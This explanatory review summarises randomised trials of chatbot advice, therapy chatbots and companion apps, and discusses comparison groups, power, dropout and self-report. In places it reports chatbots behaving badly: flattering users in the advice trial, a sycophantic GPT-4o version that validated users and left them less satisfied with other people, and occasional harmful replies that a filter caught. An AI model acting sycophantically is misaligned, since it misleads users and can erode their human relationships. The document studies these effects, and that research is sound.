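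In the 2025 version, younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow advice. People also followed advice more often when they found it surprising. In an exploratory analysis, they followed it more often after chats in which the model flattered them or seemed to seek their approval, but an overall sycophancy score was not clearly linked to following advice. This doesn't show that flattery makes people follow advice, because users who invite flattery may also be more eager to please.

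Some of the 75% of people who reported following the chatbot's advice might have done the same thing without it. Someone who was already planning to ring her sister could be advised to do so, ring her, and truthfully report that she followed the advice. To measure the chatbot's influence on behaviour, researchers would have to ask people before the chat what they planned to do, or ask the hobby group whether they had done the same things without being advised to.

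### Why followers and non-followers aren't comparable

Advice can only help people who follow it, as some critics of the null result will point out. In the 2025 version, followers in the advice groups gained 0.11 more well-being by follow-up than non-followers (interval 0.06 to 0.15). But chance didn't decide who followed the advice, so this difference combines any effect of following it with any difference that would have existed anyway. Followers may be more motivated, have easier problems or have more free time.

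The hobby group's results suggest that the second part is large. People who followed advice about their hobby gained 0.17 more than those who didn't (0.06 to 0.28), which is at least as big a gap as in the advice groups. The more likely explanations seem to be that people who were ready to make changes would have felt better anyway, or that people who like to give a study good news reported both following the advice and improving. A less likely explanation is that trying a new recipe is as good for people as having a difficult talk with their boss.

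The timing also counts against the idea that following the advice simply caused larger gains. Right after the chat, before anyone could have followed the advice, people who would later follow it had already gained more than the others, by 0.05 in the advice groups and 0.13 in the hobby group.

Asking people whether the advice helped doesn't solve this problem. At follow-up, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the advice had made them feel better. Followers gave higher ratings than non-followers, by almost the same amount in the advice groups (1.00 point) as in the hobby group (0.98). A company with data only from the advice groups could easily have mistaken the gap for proof that its advice worked.

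### Why dividing by the difference in following doesn't help

There is a standard way to estimate the effect of a treatment when some people don't take it. Suppose a clinic sends vaccination reminders to a random half of its patients. If the reminders raise vaccination by 50 percentage points and cut infections by 2 points, the vaccine must have prevented infection in 4% of the patients who got vaccinated because of the reminder. The general formula, with *F* = 1 for people who took the treatment and *F* = 0 for the rest, is

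effect of treatment = (E[*Y* | *W* = 1] − E[*Y* | *W* = 0]) ÷ (E[*F* | *W* = 1] − E[*F* | *W* = 0]).

With *F* standing for following advice, this gives −0.02 ÷ 0.16, or about −0.13, for the 2025 results. Dividing the ends of the interval by 0.16 gives a range from −0.44 to 0.25. The range is so wide because dividing by a small difference in following magnifies every error in the well-being estimate. More importantly, the number doesn't measure the effect of following advice.

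The formula works only if being assigned to a group affects the outcome solely through the treatment. A reminder letter probably won't prevent an infection unless the patient gets vaccinated. But a chat about a personal problem can affect someone's mood even if they don't follow any advice, and the groups in this trial already differed by 0.09 before anyone had time to act on the advice.

*F* also means something different in each group. In the advice groups it means acting on advice about a personal problem, while in the hobby group it might mean acting on a suggestion such as buying a better tennis racket. So the 16-point gap isn't the share of people whom the trial moved from following no advice to following some. Counting hobby advice as no advice would make the denominator 0.76 and the estimate −0.03, but the chat could still affect well-being directly. The method also assumes that nobody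 would follow hobby advice but ignore advice about a personal problem, though plenty of people might.

A better test would give everyone the same kind of chat, then remind a randomly chosen half of them to act on the advice. The reminders could also affect mood directly, but much less than a different 20-minute conversation would.

### The smallest effect the trial could detect

A trial that finds no difference is informative only if it would probably have found one that mattered. The smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is

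smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀),

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the sizes of the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the result is an effect size.

The 2025 version had 2,046 people in the advice groups, which leaves 256 for the hobby group. If both lost 5% by follow-up, about 1,946 and 244 remained. The smallest detectable effect is then

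2.80 × √(1/1,946 + 1/244) ≈ 0.19.

The small hobby group limits the precision. Two equal groups with the same total would have lowered the smallest detectable effect to 0.12. The researchers split people evenly across nine groups because they also wanted to compare versions of the advice, so only a ninth got the hobby chat. They based the sample size on comparable studies and didn't calculate beforehand how many people they needed. If the 2026 version also put a ninth of its participants in the hobby group, the smallest effect it could detect is about 0.11.

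The 0.19 is in units of the spread in people's *changes* in well-being. This spread is much smaller than the spread in their scores, because most people who are doing well one week are still doing well three weeks later. The correlation between scores at different times was at least 0.89. The width of the follow-up interval implies that changes had a spread of about 0.4 points, so the trial could detect a difference of about 0.19 × 0.4, or 0.08 points. Because changes varied little, the interval was narrow even though the comparison group was fairly small.

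The trial was much less sensitive to individual harm. If 7% of the hobby group got worse, about 12% of the advice groups would have had to get worse for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would probably have missed an increase from 7% to 9%, though across a million users that would mean 20,000 more people getting worse. Something that happens to one user in 5,000, such as a severe crisis, would probably not have happened to anyone in the trial.

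### What the null result excludes

The follow-up interval runs from −0.07 to 0.04, so advice is unlikely to have a lasting average benefit of more than about 0.04 over a hobby chat. If the benefit were 0.04, a randomly chosen person from the advice groups would have about a 51% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person from the hobby group. This nearly rules out a worthwhile average gain for similar people after one similar conversation.

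The trial doesn't rule out gains in one part of life. The well-being score combines items about sleep, aches, work, mood and social life, and it captured only 27% of the variation in people's answers. Someone who made up with her brother might still sleep badly and dislike her job, so her score would hardly change. Asking everyone before and after how bad their particular problem was would have been a more sensitive test. An average effect of zero also doesn't show that nobody benefited. Good advice for some people and bad advice for others could cancel out, although the similar rates of worsening symptoms make a large split less likely.

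The comparison group also limits what the null result can mean. The estimate is a difference between two effects:

advice vs hobby chat = (advice vs no chat) − (hobby chat vs no chat).

If advice and hobby talk both raised well-being by 0.1 compared with no chat, the trial would show no difference between them. Nobody can check this directly, because every participant talked to a chatbot. But both groups ended up roughly where they had started, so if either chat had a lasting benefit, well-being would have fallen without it. That is possible, but there is no particular reason to expect it in a broadly representative sample over a few weeks in July.

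The hobby chat was still a sensible choice, because it gives people most of the attention, novelty and expectation of feeling better that they would get from any friendly chat. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) used a similar design to test whether a chatbot could make people more aware that they might be wrong. Its 400 participants had either a guided reflective dialogue or a control chat of equal length, and answered the questionnaire again 14 days later.

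Comparing advice with the hobby chat can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of talking about a problem. For that, the trial would need a third group whose chatbot asked about the problem but gave no suggestions. If that group did as well as the advice groups, the suggestions added nothing. A group that talked to a friend would show whether people are better off asking a chatbot or a person. Each added group makes every comparison less precise unless the trial also recruits more people.

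### One short chat with ordinary users

Most people who rely on chatbots for advice come back after the first 20 minutes, perhaps with a friend's reply or because the first plan failed. Advice might help only when it can respond to what has happened since, and the trial can't test this. The researchers also avoided testing the heavy, prolonged use behind the most alarming reports of harm, partly for ethical reasons. Longer trials of chatbots built for mental health, and of companionship over weeks, come closer to such use, but more participants tend to drop out. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial with 486 students, only 74% of one group and 70% of the other completed the final survey.

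The participants were also ordinary adults rather than people looking for help. Many had probably chosen a problem because the study asked for one, and someone who is mostly content has little room to improve. The result may therefore not apply to people in distress. Looking only at the worst-off participants in the 2025 data can't settle this, because the smallest detectable effect in a tenth of the sample would be about 0.6, and a medium-sized benefit could easily be missed.

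The 75% figure is uncertain because it relies on people's own reports of whether they followed the advice. They may misremember what they did, or say they followed it because they think the researchers want to hear that. Errors in these reports would not affect the well-being comparison, which uses only the group each person was in.

The chatbots in the trial had a safeguard that consumer products may lack. A second model checked every reply and made the chatbot rewrite any that looked harmful. In the 2025 version, a later manual review judged 0.09% of replies potentially harmful, and 22 people would have seen at least one without the filter. In the 2026 version, the corresponding figures are 0.33% of replies and 73 people, or 1.13% of participants. Telling the chatbot to be safe made no measurable difference to how often it produced such replies in the 2025 version.

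The filter can't explain why the average effect was close to zero. Even if each of those 22 people had lost a full point of well-being, an enormous drop, the average would have fallen by only about 0.01. But because the advice was filtered, the study can't show that unfiltered advice is safe. It is hard to know how much harmful advice the filter missed, since the professionals whose judgements trained it often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers dropped the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples, the filter separated clearly safe from clearly harmful replies with 96% accuracy, but advice about a marriage or a friendship is seldom that clear-cut.

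### Does personalised advice work better?

Of the three instructions, only the one about personal information made a reliable difference in the 2025 version. It raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and well-being at follow-up by 0.05. The comparison is between two randomly assigned halves of the advice groups, so it is stronger evidence than comparing people who followed the advice with people who did not. But people who got personalised advice did no better than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues therefore think personal information probably offset a small negative effect of discussing one's problems, rather than adding a benefit.

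*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study from September 2026, at first seems to contradict the result on following advice. Its 992 participants talked with a chatbot about relationships on each of five days. One group's chatbot had a profile drawn from a long survey, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's had no personal information. After the first day, people with the personalised versions were less inclined to take the advice, with effect sizes of −0.41 for the survey version and −0.35 for the memory version. These are larger than ordinary effect sizes would be, because the researchers divided by the variation left over after accounting for stable differences between people.

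The researchers suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know the user before any rapport has formed. But on the first day the memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on, so it knew no more about the user than the unpersonalised version. It did have the same personalisation instructions as the survey version, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these may explain the difference. The raw figures are consistent with this. The memory version, which had only the instructions, scored 0.34 points below the unpersonalised chatbot, and the survey version, which had the instructions and a full profile, scored 0.39 points below it. The personal information itself may therefore have made almost no difference.

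Willingness to take advice rose in all three groups over the week, and faster with the survey version than with the unpersonalised one. The researchers' estimates imply that about half the original gap, or 0.19 points, remained on the fifth day, although they describe the survey version as catching up. The evidence for the faster rise is weak (p = 0.046) and comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers didn't correct for the many outcomes they tested.

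The two studies also measured different things. Each day, the DeepMind participants rated how willing they were to accept and act on advice about an assigned topic. The British participants chose their own problem and reported weeks later what they had done. Someone could dislike a chatbot mentioning her divorce and still find, two weeks later, that its suggestion suited her better than a general one. The DeepMind study was also designed to detect effect sizes of 0.30 or more, so it would probably have missed a benefit as small as the British increase in following advice, which corresponds to an effect size of about 0.1.

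*Tailored to you* also shows why the choice of comparison group matters. After five days, people with the unpersonalised and memory versions felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before the study. People with the survey version didn't show this decline for friends and experts. The difference between versions comes from a randomised comparison, though it was statistically reliable only for experts. The decline is harder to interpret because everyone in the study got advice from a chatbot. Answering the same questions twice, or spending a week thinking about difficult relationships, might have had the same effect. Testing whether chatbot advice makes people more reluctant to turn to a friend would have required a group that spent those five days talking to a chatbot about something else.

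## Symptoms and distress after chatbot support

The British advice trial recruited ordinary adults, many of whom had little distress to relieve. Some trials of chatbots built for people who are depressed, anxious or getting over a breakup have found much larger effects. The largest effect on depression comes from a trial whose comparison group got no help, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the chatbot's method and how much from having something to try.

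### How researchers score symptoms

Most of the trials use one or both of two short questionnaires. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) covers nine symptoms of depression, such as low mood, poor sleep and trouble concentrating. People rate how often each one bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so totals run from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more conventionally counts as at least moderate depression. If someone used to sleep badly nearly every night and now sleeps well, her score falls by 3 points even if nothing else has changed. The GAD-7 uses the same scale for seven symptoms of anxiety, so its maximum is 21.

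### Trials against a waiting list or no help

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a Dartmouth College app that delivers therapy by text. It gave 106 adults the app for four weeks and put 104 on a waiting list to get it after the study ended. Symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating fell more in the app group than in the waiting list group, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Technology Networks' *AI Therapy Chatbot Delivers Results in Depression and Anxiety Treatment* reports that users spent about six hours with Therabot and that nearly three-quarters of them were having no other treatment. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with generalised anxiety.

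These percentages include improvement that would have happened anyway. Michael Heinz and his colleagues, who ran the trial, reported that after eight weeks PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and by 4.2 points on the waiting list, so more than half of the fall also happened without the chatbot. They reported a large effect size for depression, 0.85 to 0.90. Dividing the difference in average change by the spread of those changes gives about 0.6, so the size depends on the method of calculation.

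Distress after a breakup also tends to ease with time. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a single conversation of about 20 minutes with overit, a chatbot that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The chatbot looks for a painful belief, such as "my partner left because I wasn't good enough", then questions the evidence for it and helps the user consider another explanation. A separate request to the model checks whether the conversation has challenged the belief, because a model told to comfort and challenge at once tends only to comfort.

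The trial randomly assigned 254 adults to this conversation or to questionnaires alone. After seven days, distress fell by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the comparison group, an effect size of 0.70 among those who replied. About five weeks after the conversation, the effect size was 0.26. The chatbot group had also seen a "breakup recovery score" based on their first questionnaire, which may have influenced how they answered the next one.

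*AI for Proactive Mental Health* tested Flourish, an app that combines mood check-ins and a chatbot with suggested activities, such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. The study included 486 students from two universities and a community college in the United States, half of whom were on a waiting list. After six weeks, positive mood was higher in the app group, with an effect size of 0.33, but the groups did not differ detectably in depression, anxiety or stress. Some of the benefit came from avoiding a decline, as mindfulness held steady in the app group but fell in the waiting-list group. Most of the positive results only just reached statistical significance, and with about 15 outcomes, one or two could be due to chance. Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it.

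A waiting list can make a chatbot look better than its method deserves. A student who gets a well-being app knows that the researchers expect it to help, and she spends time putting her worries into words. A student on the waiting list gets neither the attention nor the hope. Recovery over time occurs in both groups and cancels out, which leaves roughly

difference from waiting list = effect of the method + effect of attention + effect of expecting to improve.

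Being on a waiting list may also do some harm, because people who know that help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere. In 2014, Toshi Furukawa and his colleagues combined trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people who got no treatment and weren't waiting for any.

Still, a waiting list is the right comparison for some decisions. Tong, Wong and colleagues note in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* that some patients with stable conditions in Hong Kong wait up to 100 weeks for a first public psychiatric appointment. A health service that wants to offer them a chatbot in the meantime can reasonably count attention and hope as part of the benefit, but a developer can't count them when claiming that a particular therapy technique works.

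### Trials that gave the comparison group something else

An *active comparison* gives the other group something to do or someone to talk to. This removes part of the effect of attention and expectation, but rarely all of it, because people usually know which group they are in.

The largest trial for new and expectant mothers found no benefit. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the groups in this 400-person trial differed by 0.10 points on the GAD-7 and 0.23 points on the PHQ-9 after 12 months. They also had similar rates of moderate-to-severe symptoms, emergency visits and postpartum check-ups, and slept about as long. This is probably the trial listed in Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot*, which planned to enroll the same number of people and gives the comparison group a children's book every month.

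*Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish version of Rosie, which uses vetted medical sources to answer questions about pregnancy and infants. The researchers hoped better information would reduce worry, but they didn't design Rosie as therapy. If the larger trial did test Rosie, its null result is weak evidence about chatbots that treat depression.

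Norell and colleagues compared the Spanish version of Rosie with monthly children's books in a pilot with 30 women. Over three months, anxiety in the Rosie group fell by 2.0 points and perceived stress by 12.2, both statistically significant changes. But the two groups didn't differ detectably, so the trial doesn't show that Rosie caused the improvement. With only 15 women in each group, it could reliably detect only an effect size of about 1.0 or more, so it can't rule out a smaller benefit.

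*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, JMIR Mental Health, 2026) reports a trial that used both kinds of comparison. For three weeks, one group had structured sessions with a therapy chatbot, a second talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third only filled in questionnaires. The 147 participants were adults not in psychiatric treatment. Compared with questionnaires alone, both chatbots reduced PHQ-9 depression scores, with effect sizes of 0.47 for the therapy chatbot and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither had a detectable effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale that also measures how much symptoms interfere with daily life.

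The two chatbots differed by only 0.03 on the PHQ-9, so the therapy structure added no detectable benefit. But the 95% interval ran from 0.46 in favour of the therapy chatbot to 0.39 in favour of ChatGPT, so either could have had a moderate advantage. ChatGPT may also have given useful help of its own, since its users were told to treat it like a therapy chatbot, so the result doesn't mean that both chatbots worked only through attention and hope.

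A trial in distressed university students used a more demanding comparison, between a 12-week conversational AI platform and face-to-face group therapy. The AI group ended with lower anxiety, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Group therapy also gives people attention and a reason to expect improvement, so these alone are unlikely to explain the result. The AI may have helped more because students could use it whenever they felt anxious, rather than because its conversations were better. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, Anat Schoshani and her colleagues, who ran the trial, consider AI best suited to early help or to use alongside other care.

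### Does the comparison group explain the results?

In the table, a positive effect size means that people who used the chatbot in the second column did better than the comparison group.

| Comparison | Chatbot | People | Measured after | Symptom result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Therabot | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating-disorder risk | 4 and 8 weeks | Depression: 0.85 to 0.90 |
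| Waiting list | Flourish | 486 students | 6 weeks | Depression, anxiety, stress: no detectable effect |
| Waiting list | Scripted chatbots in Hong Kong | 285 adults | 10 and 21 days | Depression: 0.26, then no detectable effect |
| Questionnaires only | overit | 254 adults after a breakup | 7 days and about 5 weeks | Breakup distress: 0.70, then 0.26 |
| Questionnaires only | Therapy chatbot; ChatGPT | 147 adults in three groups | 3 weeks | Depression: 0.47; 0.44 |
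| Children's books (probably) | Maternal health chatbot | 400 new and expectant mothers | 12 months | Depression, anxiety: no detectable effect |
| Children's books | Rosie en Español | 30 mothers | 3 months | Depression, anxiety: no detectable effect |
| ChatGPT | Therapy chatbot | 104 of the 147 adults above | 3 weeks | Depression: 0.03 |
| Group therapy | Conversational AI platform | Distressed students | 12 weeks | Lower anxiety with AI |

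All the large effects on depression or distress come from trials in which the comparison group got no help, and three of the four active comparisons found no detectable difference. But this pattern holds only in part, because Flourish had no detectable effect on depression even against a waiting list, and the AI platform did better than group therapy.

Participants' initial distress also seems to matter. Therabot's users had clinical-level symptoms and the students in the group-therapy trial were in distress, whereas the Flourish trial recruited from the general student population. Among the mothers in the Rosie pilot, anxiety initially averaged only 3.3 out of 21, which left little room for any chatbot to reduce it. Because the trials with active comparisons also differ in purpose and length, the table can't show how much each factor contributes.

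The trial by Kuta and colleagues avoids most of this problem because all three groups came from the same pool and answered the same questionnaires. The therapy chatbot's advantage was 0.47 over no help but 0.03 over ChatGPT. Menzel and colleagues want to test overit in a similar way, by comparing it with a supportive chatbot that doesn't challenge beliefs.

### Detectable and clinically meaningful change

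A large trial can detect a very small difference. PHQ-9 scores in the trial by Kuta and colleagues had a spread of about 5.7 points. With that spread and 5,000 people in each group, a trial would probably detect a difference of 0.3 points, which is too small for a patient to notice.

A *clinically meaningful* change is one large enough to matter to the patient. Researchers often find the threshold by measuring how far scores fall among patients who say they feel a little better. Kuta and colleagues use 3.3 points for the PHQ-9 and 3.7 for the GAD-7. Their two chatbots reduced PHQ-9 scores by 2.7 and 2.5 points more than questionnaires alone, which were detectable effects but below the threshold. Therabot reduced PHQ-9 scores by 3.7 points more than the waiting list, slightly above the threshold but below the 5 points that some researchers prefer.

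The null result for mothers looks more informative by this standard. If nearly all 400 participants stayed in that trial and their scores varied about as much as in the trial by Kuta and colleagues, it would probably have detected a difference of 1.6 points on the PHQ-9, about half the threshold. The chatbot is therefore unlikely to have had an average benefit large enough to matter. One reason may be that the mothers had few symptoms to begin with. The average GAD-7 score in the Rosie pilot was 3.3, so it couldn't have fallen by 3.7 points even if every symptom had disappeared.

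These thresholds describe change in one person, so they can mislead when researchers apply them to averages. An average benefit of 2.7 points could mean that everyone improved by 2.7, or that half the group improved by 5.4, a meaningful benefit, and the other half not at all. In this sample, an average benefit of 3.3 points would be an effect size of nearly 0.6. That is close to the top of the 0.11 to 0.61 range that Kuta and colleagues cite for psychotherapy for depression, so many established therapies would also fall short of this threshold.

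Counting how many people in each group improved by at least the threshold is more useful. *Mental Health Chatbot Woebot Shown to Help with Postpartum Depression and Anxiety* (Shroff, 2025) reports that over 70% of women who used Woebot, an older chatbot with scripted dialogue, had a clinically significant improvement, compared with 30% of the comparison group. If the difference is real, about two in five users improved who would not have improved otherwise. That is a very large effect, and it needs confirmation. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026), apparently the full report of the same trial, describes its aim as testing feasibility, acceptability and "preliminary efficacy". One of the researchers works for Woebot Health.

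### How dropout can change the result

Dropout can undo the balance that random assignment creates. In the breakup trial, 42 of the 121 people in the chatbot group and 41 of the 133 in the comparison group didn't answer the seven-day questionnaire. The main analysis relied, roughly, on the assumption that people who dropped out would have changed as much as similar people who stayed. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the benefit if people dropped out because the chatbot hadn't helped them.

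Dropout could account for much of the seven-day result, but probably not all of it. Among people who replied, the chatbot group improved by 5.6 points more than the comparison group. If the missing people in both groups improved by 3.7 points, the same as those who stayed in the comparison group, the chatbot's advantage would shrink to roughly 3.6 points. If the missing chatbot users didn't improve at all, it would shrink to roughly 2.3. They would have had to get worse by nearly 7 points on average to eliminate it.

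The same check is harder for the trial by Kuta and colleagues, because they give two sets of completion figures. According to the text, 60% to 65% of each group completed the final survey. According to the table of participants, only 34% of the therapy-chatbot group did, compared with 53% of the ChatGPT group and 56% of the comparison group. Their statistical test for uneven dropout matches the table. If the table is right, the result for the therapy chatbot depends on final answers from 15 people. Participants who felt more positive about AI at the start were also more likely to stay, so people inclined to like a chatbot may be overrepresented in the final answers.

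### How long the relief lasts

The breakup chatbot's advantage shrank from 5.6 points after a week to 2.6 after five weeks. Its users improved slightly further over that time, but the comparison group improved more. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the conversation sped up a recovery that was already under way. Even if both groups eventually recover equally well, a month with less distress is a real benefit. However, the participants' relationships had ended almost 18 months earlier on average, so the trial provides little evidence about the first weeks after a breakup.

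Scripted chatbots had a shorter effect in the trial by Tong and colleagues. The 285 participants could complete ten short sessions, one a day, on subjects such as anger and loneliness. After ten days, depression was lower than in the waiting-list group, but on day 21 the difference was no longer detectable. Menzel and colleagues cite a study of 12 single-session digital programs for depression in which nearly all brought immediate improvement, but only two still had an effect after four weeks. By contrast, Therabot still had an advantage over the waiting list four weeks after the treatment period ended.

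### Whether people who liked the chatbot felt better

People rated the breakup chatbot well, and their distress fell. When asked how likely they were to recommend the app, on a scale from 0 to 10, people in the chatbot group averaged 7.9 and those in the comparison group 5.8, an effect size of about 0.9. That is larger than the effect on distress after a week and more than three times the effect on distress after five weeks. The comparison group's average was above the midpoint of the scale even though those people had only filled in questionnaires.

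Of the students in the Flourish trial who described their experience with the app, 58% said without prompting that their overall well-being had improved. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* treats these comments as support for its well-being results. But students who used the app did not differ detectably from those on the waiting list in depression, anxiety or stress, so the comments would have been a poor guide to those symptoms. Mothers in the Rosie pilot also found the chatbot useful and supportive, although they did no better than mothers who got books. They used it a lot, but the researchers paid them 50 cents for each health question they asked, up to $50.

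Willingness to use a chatbot was also a poor guide to symptom improvement in the trial by Kuta and colleagues. About 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all nine sessions, compared with 39% of the therapy-chatbot group, but depression fell by almost the same amount in both groups.

Instead of satisfaction, some researchers measure users' trust in and collaboration with the chatbot, which they call the therapeutic alliance. Therabot's users reported a strong alliance, and their symptoms improved. In the trial comparing AI with group therapy, students who felt a stronger alliance used the AI more, and ReachMD reports that this was indirectly linked to improvement. But the researchers couldn't assign the alliance at random, so some students may have felt a stronger alliance because they were already getting better.

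## Loneliness and relationships over weeks of use

A chatbot can lift someone's mood every evening for a month and leave them just as lonely at the end. A trial of a single conversation can't detect this, and neither can a study that measures how people feel just before and after each chat.

Suppose a woman scores 50 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 100. Each evening she talks to a chatbot and her score drops to 44, but by morning it is back at 50. A researcher who measures her before and after every chat for two weeks records 14 drops of 6 points, while one who compares the first morning with the last finds no change. Now suppose the chats gradually replace phone calls to her friends, and her morning score rises to 53. Her score still drops by 6 points every evening, so the before-and-after comparison gives the same result even though she has become lonelier.

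Short-term relief from loneliness is well documented. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, people felt less lonely right after talking to a companion chatbot. The drop was about as large as after talking to another person, and larger than after watching online videos. In their paper on accumulative risks, Li and colleagues cite research in which such drops recurred over a week of use.

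### A stranger, a chatbot or a journal

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial there in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with a chatbot called Sam, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. The researchers designed Sam to act like an ideal friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in. They measured mood after each day's activity, and loneliness before the study and on day 15. For loneliness they used the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire about feelings such as being left out.

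*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and that they ended up less lonely than students who wrote in a journal. Students who talked to Sam, a chatbot, ended up no less lonely than the journal group, even though their mood was less negative after chatting than the journal group's was after writing. Measuring only daily mood would have made Sam seem more helpful than a journal.

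The amount of texting and the warmth of the replies don't explain why the human partners did better. Both groups exchanged eight to ten messages a day on average, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, suspects that caring for someone else helps people feel less lonely. The trial didn't test this, because the researchers didn't vary how much care the students gave.

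Students paired with a fellow student met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and a third of them exchanged contact details at the end. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with someone who could become a friend, rather than with texting alone. The comparison is still useful to a university that wants to help new students, since pairing them up costs little.

If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.4, so the trial might have missed a smaller lasting benefit from Sam. Most of the students also weren't very lonely at the start and had plenty of people around them. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, thinks a companion chatbot might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults. In her thesis on the trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*,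 Li (2025) calls the result "initial evidence". UBC says the trial doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier.

A three-week trial of Replika, a popular companion app, didn't find a lasting benefit either. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups didn't differ detectably in loneliness or in "social health", a score based on questions about belonging and satisfaction with social life. A trial of this size can reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.45 or more, so Replika could still have had a modest benefit or harm.

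The Replika group reported more desire for company than the word-game group after one and two weeks. On a five-point scale, they averaged 1.95 and then 1.94 for statements such as "I want or need someone to talk to right now", compared with 1.46 and 1.49 in the word-game group. By day 21 the difference was no longer detectable. The earlier difference could be good if the chats made people more sociable, or bad if they left people feeling that they lacked company.

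Users' impressions of Replika were a poor guide to their social health scores. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to report that it had helped their relationships with family and friends (correlations of 0.61 to 0.71). But seeing it as humanlike had no detectable link with their social health scores.

### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

Sam was very supportive, but the UBC researchers didn't compare it with a less supportive chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 American adults, including comparisons of this kind. The chatbots all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their reasoning. A neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a second request to a language model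 removed any validating phrases from its replies. Two of the studies also had a challenging version that pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

Ibrahim and colleagues first asked 228 people what support they would want in a personal situation, either from someone close to them or from an AI. People valued emotional support (*d* = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (0.64) more from a person than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from both. Another 391 people then discussed a situation of their own with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (0.54) and recognition (0.73), the two kinds of support that the first group had wanted more from a person, but not for information.

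A single chat also changed what people expected from a friend, partner or relative. Of 592 people who talked through a situation with one of the two chatbots, those who used the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand (0.18), though they may never have had that conversation. They also felt more strongly that they had talked about the situation enough (0.26).

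Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, and it remembered nothing between conversations. The researchers chose topics where agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. This made differences between the chatbots easier to detect, but may also have made those differences larger than they would be in ordinary use.

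The researchers *preregistered* the study, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They named four *primary* outcomes, the measures the study was mainly designed to test, and labelled some other measures *exploratory*. A study with many measures will probably find some differences by chance, so an exploratory result is weaker evidence until another study confirms it.

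| Measure | Primary outcome? | Sycophantic vs neutral chatbot (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to close friends and family | Yes | 0.19 |
| Feeling understood by other people | Yes | −0.08, not detectable |
| Awareness that one might be wrong | Yes | 0.01, not detectable |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Yes | 0.06, not detectable |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | No, exploratory | −0.20 |
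| Time spent with others | No | −0.03, not detectable |

Of the four primary outcomes, only the preference for asking friends and family for advice differed detectably between the groups. People with the sycophantic chatbot still preferred to ask friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than people with the neutral chatbot.

The more worrying result, lower satisfaction with other people, is exploratory. People who used the sycophantic chatbot averaged 5.51 out of 7 on this measure, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. A random person from the sycophantic group would have about a 44% chance of being more satisfied than a random person from the neutral group. The difference remained statistically significant after a correction for comparing several chatbots, but another study should repeat the test with satisfaction as a primary outcome.

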